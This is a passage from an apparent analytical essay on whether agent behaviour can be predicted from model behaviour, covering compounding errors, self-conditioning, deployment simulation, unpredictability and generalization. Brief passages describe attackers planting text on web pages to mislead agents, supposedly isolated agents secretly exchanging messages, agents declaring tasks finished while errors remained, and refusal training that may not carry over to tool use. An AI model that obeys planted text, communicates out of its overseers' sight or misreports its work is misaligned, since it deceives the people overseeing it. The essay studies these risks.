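The probability that call $t$ receives the context $c$ is the sum of $P_t(s)$ over all states $s$ with $f(s)=c$. Averaging this over the calls in a run gives the induced context distribution. The first context depends only on the starting state and the scaffold, but the model's outputs can affect every later context.

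Each context depends only on earlier outputs, so there is no logical circle. Someone who knew the model, the scaffold and the transition rule exactly could calculate the distribution before the run. That was possible in the memory example, where a single note passed between two sessions, but nobody can do it for a coding agent with a shell and web access. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell faced the same difficulty with programs that learn to play video games. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011), they point out that when a system's dynamics are unknown and complex, one cannot calculate the distribution and can only sample it by running the system.

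Those samples go out of date when the model changes. If the developer in the memory example switches from a model that writes bad notes 10% of the time to one that does so 1% of the time, a test set collected from the old model will contain ten times too many bad notes, even though the scaffold hasn't changed.

### Errors per call and errors per run

Suppose a tester has a description of the model that predicts its output on each context, and counts a miss whenever the prediction is wrong. If the chance of a miss is at most $\varepsilon$ on every possible context, a run of $T$ calls contains at most $T\varepsilon$ misses on average. This bound holds whatever contexts arise, because expected values add, so the tester does not need to know the induced distribution.

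A similar bound holds for a description that gives probabilities. If the probability it gives for any set of outputs is off by at most $\varepsilon$ on every context, then the probability it gives for any event in the run, such as the agent deleting the tests, is off by at most $T\varepsilon$. The bound assumes that the tester has $f$ and $g$ exactly right.

But nobody can check every context. Testers measure average error over some reference distribution, and that average can be low even if the model nearly always fails on some contexts that are rare in the distribution. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed how much this matters when a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. The record covers only the situations the expert encountered. After its first mistake, the learner may reach a situation outside the record, where its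 low error rate $\varepsilon$ on the record guarantees nothing. The chance of a first mistake within $T$ steps is at most $T\varepsilon$, and the learner may make up to $T$ mistakes as a result, so the expected number can grow as $T^2\varepsilon$.

Take a run of 100 calls with $\varepsilon = 0.001$. If errors do not spread, the expected number of mistakes is 0.1. If one mistake spoils every later call, call $t$ goes right only when no mistake has happened up to that point, which has probability $0.999^t$. The expected number is then

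$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1 - 0.999^t\right) \approx 4.9.$$

| Calls in the run | Expected mistakes if errors do not spread | Expected mistakes if one error spoils the rest | Upper bound $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

About 90% of the 100-call runs contain no mistakes, whether or not errors spread. The remaining runs average about one mistake each if errors do not spread, and about 51 if they do. A tester who used only contexts from error-free runs would measure the same 0.1% error rate in both cases.

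Most agents probably fall between these extremes, because they sometimes recover. If a spoiled run has a 10% chance of returning to normal on each later call, the expected number of mistakes over 100 calls drops from 4.9 to 0.9. A forecaster therefore needs to know both how often the model makes a first mistake and how it behaves afterward.

Even the quadratic bound assumes a fairly good reference distribution, made up of contexts from runs that have gone well so far. If the tester used short questionnaires instead, the agent's first context might be unlike anything in the test, and the average would give no bound.

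### Learning from the learner's own runs

Ross and colleagues propose a training method called DAgger (dataset aggregation), which uses situations the learner itself reaches. An expert first demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the demonstrations. Then the learner acts, and the expert labels each situation the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken. The learner trains on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the developer keeps the version that does best in validation.

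With enough rounds, the learner's extra cost over the expert's grows as $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now an error rate on situations the learners themselves reached, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could quickly repair any mistake, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows linearly with the length of the run, $T$. If some mistakes can't be repaired, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the growth is quadratic again.

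To apply this to a language model agent, a developer would run the agent, collect the contexts it reaches, and ask a person or a stronger model what the output should have been in each. The method described earlier, in which a stronger model takes over partway through a small model's run, is similar. A defender of the reduction argument can point out that the training is ordinary learning from pairs of contexts and outputs. But each new round of data requires running the whole system with the latest model, so the developer cannot study the model alone.

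Running the system may be less necessary if the original data are varied enough. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to stop at yellow lights. Human drivers who start braking usually keep braking, so the previous action predicts the next one almost perfectly. A program that learns this shortcut may brake once by mistake and then keep braking. If the human data include every situation the program will get into, and the program meets none of them more than $C$ times as often as the humans did, the extra cost is at most $TCu\varepsilon$. With 100 steps, $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $u = 1$ and $C = 5$, this bound is 0.5, compared with 10 for the quadratic bound.

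Test contexts therefore have to cover the agent's contexts but do not have to match them exactly. But long contexts almost never repeat word for word, so a tester would have to decide which ones are similar enough to count as the same.

### When longer runs need no extra demonstrations

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that a learner can avoid the quadratic growth by copying recorded demonstrations, without DAgger's extra rounds. They study learners that minimize log loss, the usual objective for language models, which penalizes a learner more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. They bound the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the run, rather than the average error per step. A run that departs can lose at most the whole score, so the bound on the expected loss in score is not multiplied again by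 the number of steps.

If the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same situation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner falls short of the expert's score by at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ is the range of the total score, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses from. The length of the run does not appear in the formula. If a run is scored only as pass or fail, longer runs need no extra demonstrations. If every step can earn up to one point, $R$ equals the number of steps, and the shortfall grows linearly with that number.

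This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result, which applies to any learner with a given average error, including one whose rare mistakes occur where they do the most harm. Foster and colleagues describe conditions under which training rules out such learners, but language model agents meet only some of those conditions.

| Condition | Do agents meet it? |
|---|---|
| Training minimizes log loss | Yes for pretraining and for fine-tuning on demonstrations, but not for reinforcement learning |
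| The learner uses the same parameters at every step | Yes, if the weights are fixed |
| The learner could represent the expert's policy exactly | Doubtful, since the expert may be a larger model, or a person who knows things that are not in the context |
| The expert is deterministic, or single actions change the final result only slightly | People solve the same task in many ways, and while an agent can often undo an edit, it cannot unsend an email |
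| The demonstrations come from the system in which the learner will act | Only if someone recorded runs with the same scaffold and a similar environment |

Foster and colleagues varied the length of the run from 50 to 500 steps in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found no increase in the shortfall. The shortfall did grow with length for small transformers that had to close sequences of brackets in the right order, which the researchers attribute to longer sequences needing a more complex policy. The bracket task is the closest of these tests to language modeling, but it is still very different from what a coding agent does.

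The theory also guarantees less when the learner cannot represent the expert's behavior, because error can again depend on the length of the run. Foster and colleagues expect that copying recorded demonstrations will often be unstable in practice, and they consider current theory too coarse to explain when. Feedback need not make long runs disproportionately unreliable, and only experiments can settle whether it does for a particular agent.

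### A running sum

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests language models for this kind of feedback with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On each turn it gets one word and must add that word's number to a running total, then reply with only the new total.

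Almost all of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of them, had less than a 50% chance of getting 15 totals in a row right. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would not fall that low until turn 69. Accuracy per turn must therefore have fallen during the run, either because the context grew longer or because it contained the model's earlier mistakes.

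To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. The context stayed about the same length, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was. This is self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier ones.

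Larger models coped better with long histories, but not with errors in them. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters were nearly perfect on turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy also fell steadily as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is a side effect of training models to predict likely text, since the most likely continuation of a history full of wrong answers may be another wrong answer.

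The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking a Gemma3 model to think step by step did not give it the same protection. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning trained the thinking models to produce correct answers rather than likely text. The other is that the software removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they started each turn afresh. If the second explanation is right, some of the protection comes from how the software builds the context rather than from the weights.

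Gemma3-12B, which did not think, also kept going for longer when it received only the most recent turns. Limiting the history works for a running sum because the last total contains everything the model needs, but a coding agent that lost its early turns might also lose the user's instructions.

These results come from one artificial task and a limited set of models. To check whether agents show something similar, Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs. They estimate that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on simulated household tasks resembled self-conditioning. These are judgments made after the fact, since nobody removed the errors from those histories to see what the agents would have done.

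### A counter that stays wrong

An error can also persist without making the model less accurate on later steps. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, a ledger of 400 records to process one at a time. For each record, the model had to write the number of records so far, followed by a few easy items such as the sum of two numbers. It never got the count wrong in 20 runs (8,000 steps).

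At about step 100, Serval then edited a single line of the history, adding ten to the count in the model's own answer. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still ten too high up to 20 steps later. In another 20 runs with the same change, a reminder of the true count preceded each later message, and the model returned to the correct count within two steps every time.

Sinha and colleagues score an answer as correct if it updates the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. By the same rule, nearly every line after Serval's change would be correct because the model kept adding one, even though the resulting count was useless. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that reuse an early mistake, such as a missing filter in a database query, and then produce results that are consistent with each other but wrong.

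The reminder also worked under repeated disruption. With a block of irrelevant text before each message, the count went wrong within 200 steps in 15 of 20 runs. No runs failed when the true count was added after that text, but 19 of 20 failed when neutral text of the same length was added instead. A single reminder was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one after their first mistake, eight had the right count for at least the next five steps, and four of those eight later went wrong again.

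Serval's program always supplied the correct number. A scaffold could easily do that for a count of records, but it would need an independent check to tell an agent whether a bug is really fixed. The experiment also covers only one small model, and the task required the model to carry the count forward, so continuing from the last number was reasonable.

### What tests on clean contexts miss

These experiments support the reduction argument in one respect. Sinha and colleagues and Serval both produced their effects by editing text, without tools or an environment, so the effects passed entirely through the context. The errors don't have to be the model's own. *Pigeonholing* (2026) placed wrong answers, drawn at random from the available options, in the context and found that models often repeated them, and did so more often as the number of wrong answers grew. Averaged over several subjects,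 performance fell by 10% to 62%, depending on the model. A researcher can therefore study how a model reacts to past mistakes without building an agent.

But testing only single steps on clean contexts would have revealed almost nothing wrong. Most of the models could do the first sum, and Serval's counter never failed until he interfered with it. Finding the problem required histories that contained errors, and judging how serious it is requires some idea of how many errors the agent will add to its own history.

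A simple model shows how the two fit together. Suppose that the chance of an error on the next turn is $\varepsilon + kh$, where $h$ is the share of earlier turns that contain an error and $k$ measures how strongly the model reacts to them. In a long enough run, the error rate settles where it reproduces itself:

$$h = \varepsilon + kh, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-k} \quad\text{for } k<1.$$

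With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the long-run error rate is 2% if $k = 0.5$ and 5% if $k = 0.8$. The 5% rate is five times what a test on clean contexts would show, though a run may take many turns to reach it. If $k$ is 1 or more, the error rate keeps rising until it reaches a ceiling.

A defender of the reduction argument could measure $\varepsilon$ and $k$ by injecting histories with different shares of errors, and then calculate the long-run rate without running the agent. That would be a success for the science of models, but it works only if the share of errors is all that matters about the history. This is plausible for a list of sums and much less so for a repository that an agent has been editing for two days.

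### Drift and recovery in longer runs

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, report stable levels of this kind in conversations. They ran three open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, for eight to ten turns. At each turn they measured how far the model's token probabilities were from GPT-4.1's on the same history. The distance fluctuated around a fairly steady level instead of growing without limit. Reminding the model of its goal lowered that level, from an estimated 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller Llama model.

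This is weak evidence about long agent runs. Ten turns are too few to rule out slow growth. Both models also received the same history, so the measure could miss a conversation that had gone wrong as a whole if both continued it in the same way. Dongre and colleagues present their equations as a way of interpreting the results, not as a full description of how models behave. Their results do show that worsening with every turn is not inevitable.

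Small models often fail to recover from their own mistakes in tasks with tools. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B made at least one error in 79% of runs on one benchmark and 96% on another, according to a stronger model that judged the steps. The agent recovered from 19% of its faulty steps, and it corrected every error in 14% of the runs that contained any.

Telling a model that something failed does not always help. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small models that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail, and considers the effect of leaving the text of that call in the context. It points out that clearing the context stops the model from copying the call but also discards the explanation of what went wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a compromise in which each part of a task has its own context, so that an error in one part is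 less likely to spread to the others. It also notes that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse.

### A clean history and a faulty world

An error in a running sum exists only in its history, but an agent's mistakes also leave files changed and emails sent. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) notes that revising a decision in the context does not undo its effects on the environment. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves matching copies of the context and the environment during a run, so that an agent can return both to an earlier point while keeping information from the failed attempt.

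Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens if only the history changes. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue 319 saved runs of a planning task from the point where an agent had entered a wrong value. When the history falsely recorded that the agent had entered the correct value, the models got 44% of the next few entries right, compared with 50% when the history was left alone. With a truthful note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value, they got 66% right, compared with 51% with a neutral note. Besides being true, the truthful note had the advantages of coming from the user and stating that the entry still needed fixing.

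Someone who had learned from the running sum that error-free histories are better might have made the edit that did harm. A history with no visible errors is also weak evidence that a run went well. Pakhomov and colleagues drew their cases from a larger set of runs, of which agents declared 1,074 finished. In 393 of those, the environment still held a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as successfully entered.

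Their second experiment changed the database while keeping the history the same. In each of 65 tasks, they stopped an agent just after it wrote to a database and left the tool's success message in the history. In half of the continuations, they secretly undid the write. The same two models completed 49% of the tasks when the write was still there and 28% when it was not. When the message instead said that the write had failed, they completed 38% with the write there and 45% without it.

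With the success message in place, the first context after the interruption was identical whether or not the write had happened. The difference of about 20 points could therefore arise only later, when the database responded to the model's actions. Replaying the first call, however many times, could not have distinguished the two cases.

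## The number and unpredictability of possible contexts

Someone can accept that the model and its contexts determine an agent's outputs and still object that this does little to help predict those outputs, because nobody can list the possible contexts or foresee which ones will arise. The number of possible contexts and the difficulty of predicting the actual ones are separate problems, because a system can have very few possible contexts and still be unpredictable.

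### Counting the contexts

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of one million, the number of different contexts that fill the window is

$$(10^5)^{10^6} = 10^{5{,}000{,}000}.$$

Including shorter contexts raises the total by only about one part in 100,000. There are $10^{80}$ possible sequences of just sixteen tokens, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish that no scaffold would build, but the remaining ones are still too numerous to list. Suppose that in a realistic context of one million tokens, 99% of the tokens are determined by the rest, and each of the other 10,000 is a choice between two options. There would then be $2^{10{,}000}$ possible contexts, or about $10^{3{,}010}$.

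The number of possible contexts does not by itself show that agents are hard to test. A chat message of 100 tokens has $10^{500}$ possible forms, yet researchers learn a lot about chat models by testing them on a few thousand messages. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one, because the accuracy of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population.

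### What clean tests can guarantee

Suppose a tester draws $n$ contexts at random from those the agent meets in use, and the model fails on none of them. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, however many contexts are possible. A service that makes a million model calls a day could still have 300 failures daily. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about three million tests without a failure.

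The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the 10,000 contexts come from 100 runs of 100 calls each, they may amount to only 100 independent tests. The upper bound is then a failure in about 3% of runs. If a bad run fails on every call, the failure rate per call could also be 3%, which is 30,000 failures a day instead of 300.

The bound also fails if the tests leave out some kinds of context. Suppose one call in 100 involves a kind of web page that the tester never included, and the model fails on half of those calls. The true failure rate is then at least 0.5%, or 5,000 failures a day, but the tester could keep getting clean results however many more of these tests they ran.

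Testers can get more from each test by estimating how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with a particular unwanted behavior. They take the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extrapolate to the riskiest query in a much larger set. Their method assumes that if $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

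$$\log\frac{1}{n} \approx a\,\psi + b, \qquad \psi = -\log\big(-\log Q(n)\big),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are two numbers estimated from the test.

In an invented example, $Q(100)$ is $10^{-6}$ and $Q(1{,}000)$ is $10^{-4}$, so the tenfold increase in queries has reduced the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The formula implies that each further tenfold increase will do the same, so the riskiest query in 10,000 has a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

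When Jones and colleagues applied this to requests for help with dangerous substances, 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk, and the forecasts underestimated it 34% of the time. But these requests were single queries to a model, and the method assumes that inputs in testing and in use follow the same distribution. As in the memory example, replacing the model can change that distribution even if nothing else changes.

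### Tests built from real use

One way to get the right distribution is to take contexts from earlier use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers take the opening parts of past conversations, have a new model write the next response, and check it for misbehavior. They can then compare this forecast with what users encounter after release. They tracked 20 categories of undesired behavior this way, including lying about tools. The researchers still consider stress tests necessary for situations that are rare in ordinary use.

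They describe tool use as the hardest case because a faithful rerun may require rebuilding outside systems as they were during the original conversation. The old conversations also contain the previous model's replies, which matters more in a long agent run than for a single next response.

Developers of customer service agents face a similar limit. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank simulates batches of 100 conversations in under ten minutes before releasing a new version to customers. The simulations have caught failed tool calls and a server that lacked the software to parse them. But tools that would change something, such as a customer's account, return made-up responses in the right format, so the tests leave out delays, side effects and lasting changes to the bank's systems. In the trajectory formula, the simulation uses the real model with a simplified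 $g$.

### Where the unpredictability comes from

Random sampling makes individual runs hard to predict. Bjarnason and colleagues compared repeated runs of coding agents on the same tasks and found that they typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. For one model at temperature 1, the median point of divergence was the fifth token. Runs diverged even at temperature 0, where the median was the 56th token, because the software does not always produce the same text at that setting. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) reports that tiny numerical differences inside a model either die out completely or grow explosively, and that greater numerical precision only moves the boundary between the two.

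A small difference in wording can change the outcome. In two of Bjarnason and colleagues' runs on a bug in Django, a web framework, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens, then "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and later put its patch in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and fixed the bug.

But totals over many runs vary much less. At temperature 1, the model whose runs usually diverged at the fifth token solved between 28.8% and 32.4% of 500 tasks in each of ten evaluations. Sampling is also the easiest source of unpredictability to study, because anyone who can run the model can draw from the same distribution again.

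Nobody can predict everything the outside world will put in an agent's context. A web search may return a page that did not exist when the agent was tested, or a tool may start reporting errors in a new format. Some web pages may contain text that an attacker wrote to mislead agents. If a model fails on one ordinary page in a million, random testing will probably miss the failure. But an attacker who finds that page can put its text wherever agents are likely to read it, and the failure rate on ordinary pages is then a poor guide to how often the agent will fail.

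Users also give harder tasks to new models that can do more, so past requests are a poor sample of future ones. Users may interrupt a run with information that nobody had when it started.

Messages from other agents can also enter an agent's context, and developers may not know this is happening. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR found that supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages, as Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. When agents communicate, updating one agent's model can change the contexts of all the others.

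### A computer made of 29 prompts

Even with all these sources removed, there is a limit to what anyone can predict. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory with no size limit. On each cycle, a short program fetches a prompt from the memory, fills in stored values and calls the model at temperature 0. The program then searches the output for values to store and the name of the next prompt.

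Schuurmans used this system to imitate a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. At each step, the machine's current state and the symbol it reads determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program. Schuurmans chose a universal machine with 15 states and two symbols, and wrote a prompt for each state.

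Fifteen states and two symbols would make 30 different prompts, but one state ignores its symbol, so there are 29. Schuurmans ran the model on all of them, and it gave the correct output every time. With enough memory and time, the system can therefore compute anything that any other computer can.

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Likewise, no general procedure can determine whether Schuurmans's system will stop from an arbitrary starting memory, even if one knows the model, the scaffold and the memory exactly.

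The result counts against the idea that knowing how a model responds to every context is enough to predict an agent. Schuurmans tested all 29 contexts that can arise in this system, so the model's responses are fully known, yet the run as a whole can still be unpredictable. The difficulty comes from what the loop does with the memory, not from the number of possible contexts. This unpredictability is not unique to agents. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) proves that a language model can imitate a universal machine without external memory if it can generate text without limit.

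Real agents have finite memory, which weakens the conclusion. A deterministic system with finite memory and no outside input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so in principle one could run it to find out which. In practice this could take far too long, because a one-gigabyte disk has about $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible states.

Limits on the length of a run help more. If a scaffold ends every run after 200 calls, the run is certain to stop. A tester can find out what the agent does within those calls by running it, at least for one set of random draws and outside responses. Turing's result also concerns procedures that must work for every possible program, so it does not rule out predicting what a particular agent will do on ordinary tasks. Programmers, for example, can often prove that a particular loop will end.

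### Behavior that only a simulation can reveal

The philosophical version of this objection uses the idea of weak emergence. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) calls a large-scale feature of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the system's parts and the system's external conditions, but only by simulation. The external conditions include the starting state, chance events and anything that enters from outside. For an agent, the rules would be the model, $f$ and $g$, and the external conditions would include the task, the random draws and the web pages it reads.

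Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbors are alive. The R pentomino, a pattern of five live cells, grows irregularly for 1,103 steps and then stabilizes within an area of 51 by 109 cells. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find this out is to run the game.

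Weak emergence is compatible with much of the reduction argument because it requires no force or property beyond the parts and their rules, and Bedau rejects stronger forms that require one. But it challenges the step from studying parts to understanding wholes. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau (2002) points out that knowing how a part behaves alone or in simple surroundings may not reveal how it behaves in complicated ones. He contrasts simulation with the "short-cut" derivations of ordinary science, such as a formula that gives a planet's position in a thousand years without tracing its path day by day.

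*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports that some philosophers object that weak emergence is only about the limits of human knowledge. Bedau answers that it depends on whether a shortcut exists, not on whether anyone has found one. If no shortcut exists, even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to go through the steps.

For agents, this makes weak emergence hard to establish. Nobody has proved that predicting a typical coding agent's behavior requires running it, and some of that behavior can plainly be predicted without a run. The 87.5% success rate in the memory example, for instance, came from multiplying and adding a few probabilities. Predicting which file an agent will open on its fortieth call probably does require running it. The label therefore fits some questions about an agent better than others, and better research could change which questions it fits.

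Bedau also shows that weak emergence is compatible with general laws. Most random starting patterns in the Game of Life soon produce a glider, a small shape that travels across the grid. One can estimate the probability of this by running many random patterns, even without being able to predict what a particular pattern will do.

### When a few variables are enough

Defenders of the reduction argument can point out that scientists in other fields routinely predict the behavior of systems with huge numbers of possible states. A liter of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, but an engineer can predict its pressure from the temperature and the amount of gas. This works because the molecules' individual motions hardly affect the pressure. The number of possible contexts would matter just as little if a few measurable variables determined most of what agents do.

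Success on coding tasks has some variables of this kind. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, give each model $m$ and each scaffold $s$ an ability score, $\theta_m$ and $\theta_s$, and each task $j$ a difficulty score, $\beta_j$. The probability of success is then

$$P = \sigma(\theta_m + \theta_s - \beta_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The agent succeeds half the time if the combined ability equals the difficulty, and 88% of the time if the combined ability is two points higher.

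The table shows how well this formula predicts results that Ge and colleagues withheld from it. The measure is the chance that the formula ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The baseline for new pairs is each task's average success rate with other agents, and for new benchmarks it is the model's success rate on other benchmarks. The last column shows the score for the same kind of formula when it is also fitted to the withheld results.

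| What was withheld | Baseline | Prediction | Fitted to the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-scaffold pairs, SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Model-scaffold pairs, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| All of SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| All of GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

The predictions for new pairs are nearly as good as this formula allows, although the baseline shows that much of the accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard. For a new benchmark, the difficulty scores have to come from task descriptions, and the predictions are much worse. The formula fits those benchmarks well once agents' results are available, so a few numbers can summarize the results, but researchers have to run agents to find those numbers.

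*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports a similar fit of 0.937 using one number per agent and one per task. The formula was fitted to these same results, so the figure is weaker evidence of how well it predicts new ones.

Ge and colleagues' formula leaves out interactions between models and scaffolds, and they warn that leaving them out may stop working as developers train models for particular scaffolds. The formula also predicts only success. A forecast of harm that added separate model and scaffold effects was far too low for GLM-5.3 with Codex.

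The evidence about how agents work is more mixed. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, collected 345,667 runs and analyzed a sample of 27,803, covering 80 models and 50 scaffolds. They measured 318 features, such as how often an agent states a plan or uses words like "never". After subtracting the average effects of the task and the scaffold, they kept only the 79 features that were stable within a task, held up across tasks and distinguished between models. Six underlying factors summarized most of the differences between models on those features.

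This supports the idea that a model keeps some habits from one scaffold to another. But three quarters of the features failed, even though a feature could pass if the model accounted for only a tenth of the variation that remained after the adjustments. Planfulness, the tendency to keep stating the next step, was the only factor associated with greater success, and its correlation of 0.38 accounts for about 14% of the variation between models. The factors were also nearly unrelated to the models' answers on personality questionnaires, so researchers could not have learned them by asking the models.

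A single variable can do better on narrower questions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models cases with an unknown yes-or-no fact, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. They asked about each case in 16 ways, including requests for a probability, a decision and a bet. They inferred one number for the model's degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of comparisons correctly and remained accurate on question types and subjects the method had not been fitted to. Weaker models were much less predictable.

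This suggests that different contexts about the same case can share a simple cause. However, Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs change as it reasons. An agent that has just read ten files may no longer hold the belief measured at the start, and most of its decisions are not about a single yes-or-no fact.

The model's outputs as a whole may have a simpler structure. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, arranged models' token scores in large tables, with a row for each prompt and a column for each possible response. They found that each table has approximately low rank, meaning that combinations of a few basic patterns nearly reproduce it. They also generated a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts. But the patterns need not correspond to anything a person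 would recognize, and an approximation that is good on average could still miss a rare, harmful command.

None of these variables predicts rare harmful actions by agents. Ability scores predict average success, and the factors in Zhao and colleagues' study describe working style. The persona a model adopts may be a more promising predictor of harm, since some researchers use it to explain how the effects of training spread to new contexts.

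## Whether research on training covers the contexts agents meet

The last premise of the reduction argument is that the science of models covers how a model behaves on any distribution of contexts, whatever produced them. Someone can accept every other premise and still reject this one. The best-established results in deep learning science concern inputs that resemble the training data, and an agent's contexts often don't. These contexts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, with much of the text coming from tools or from the model itself. Someone who objects on these grounds can agree that agent behavior is model behavior, but would say that researchers know little about how models behave on such inputs.

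### What a generalization guarantee promises

Learning theory has a standard guarantee that makes the objection precise. Suppose a developer draws $n$ training examples independently from a distribution $D$, and training picks one function $h$ from a set $H$ of candidates. Let $\hat L(h)$ be the share of training examples that $h$ gets wrong, and $L_D(h)$ its error rate on new examples from $D$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

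$$L_D(h) \le \hat L(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

whichever function training picks. With a million candidates, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is 0.029. A function that makes no mistakes in training will then get at most 2.9% of new examples wrong.

This version is far too loose for language models. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has up to $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and the formula gives no guarantee unless the developer has more than five billion independent examples. Real networks generalize much better than the formula guarantees, and explaining why is a central problem of deep learning science.

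A tighter formula would still have the same restriction, which is that the new examples must come from $D$. If the agent's contexts come from another distribution $Q$, a weaker bound remains:

$$L_Q(h) \le L_D(h) + d(D,Q).$$

Here $d(D,Q)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $D$ and $Q$ give to any set of contexts. Suppose a model errs on 2% of contexts from $D$, and that in use 90% of its contexts come from $D$ and 10% are of a kind that $D$ never produces. Its error rate in use could be anything from 1.8% to 11.8%. If every context is of a new kind, $d$ is 1 and the bound allows any error rate at all. The model may still work well under distribution shift, but the theorem can't rule out failure.

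### Two models that agree in every chat

Low training loss leaves the same question open. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, using only chats without tool definitions. Training could produce either of these two models:

| Request | Tools in context | In the training data | Model 1 refuses | Model 2 refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | No | Yes | 99% | 99% |
| Harmless | No | Yes | 1% | 1% |
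| Harmful | Yes | No | 99% | 1% |
| Harmless | Yes | No | 1% | 1% |

Both models give the right response with probability 0.99 on every training example, so both have a log loss of $-\ln 0.99 \approx 0.01$. Their losses would still match after another million chats of the same kind. On harmful requests with tools, the first model's loss is still 0.01, but the second gives the right response with probability only 0.01, so its loss is $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$. Which model the developer gets depends on the kinds of solution that the architecture and the optimizer tend to produce.

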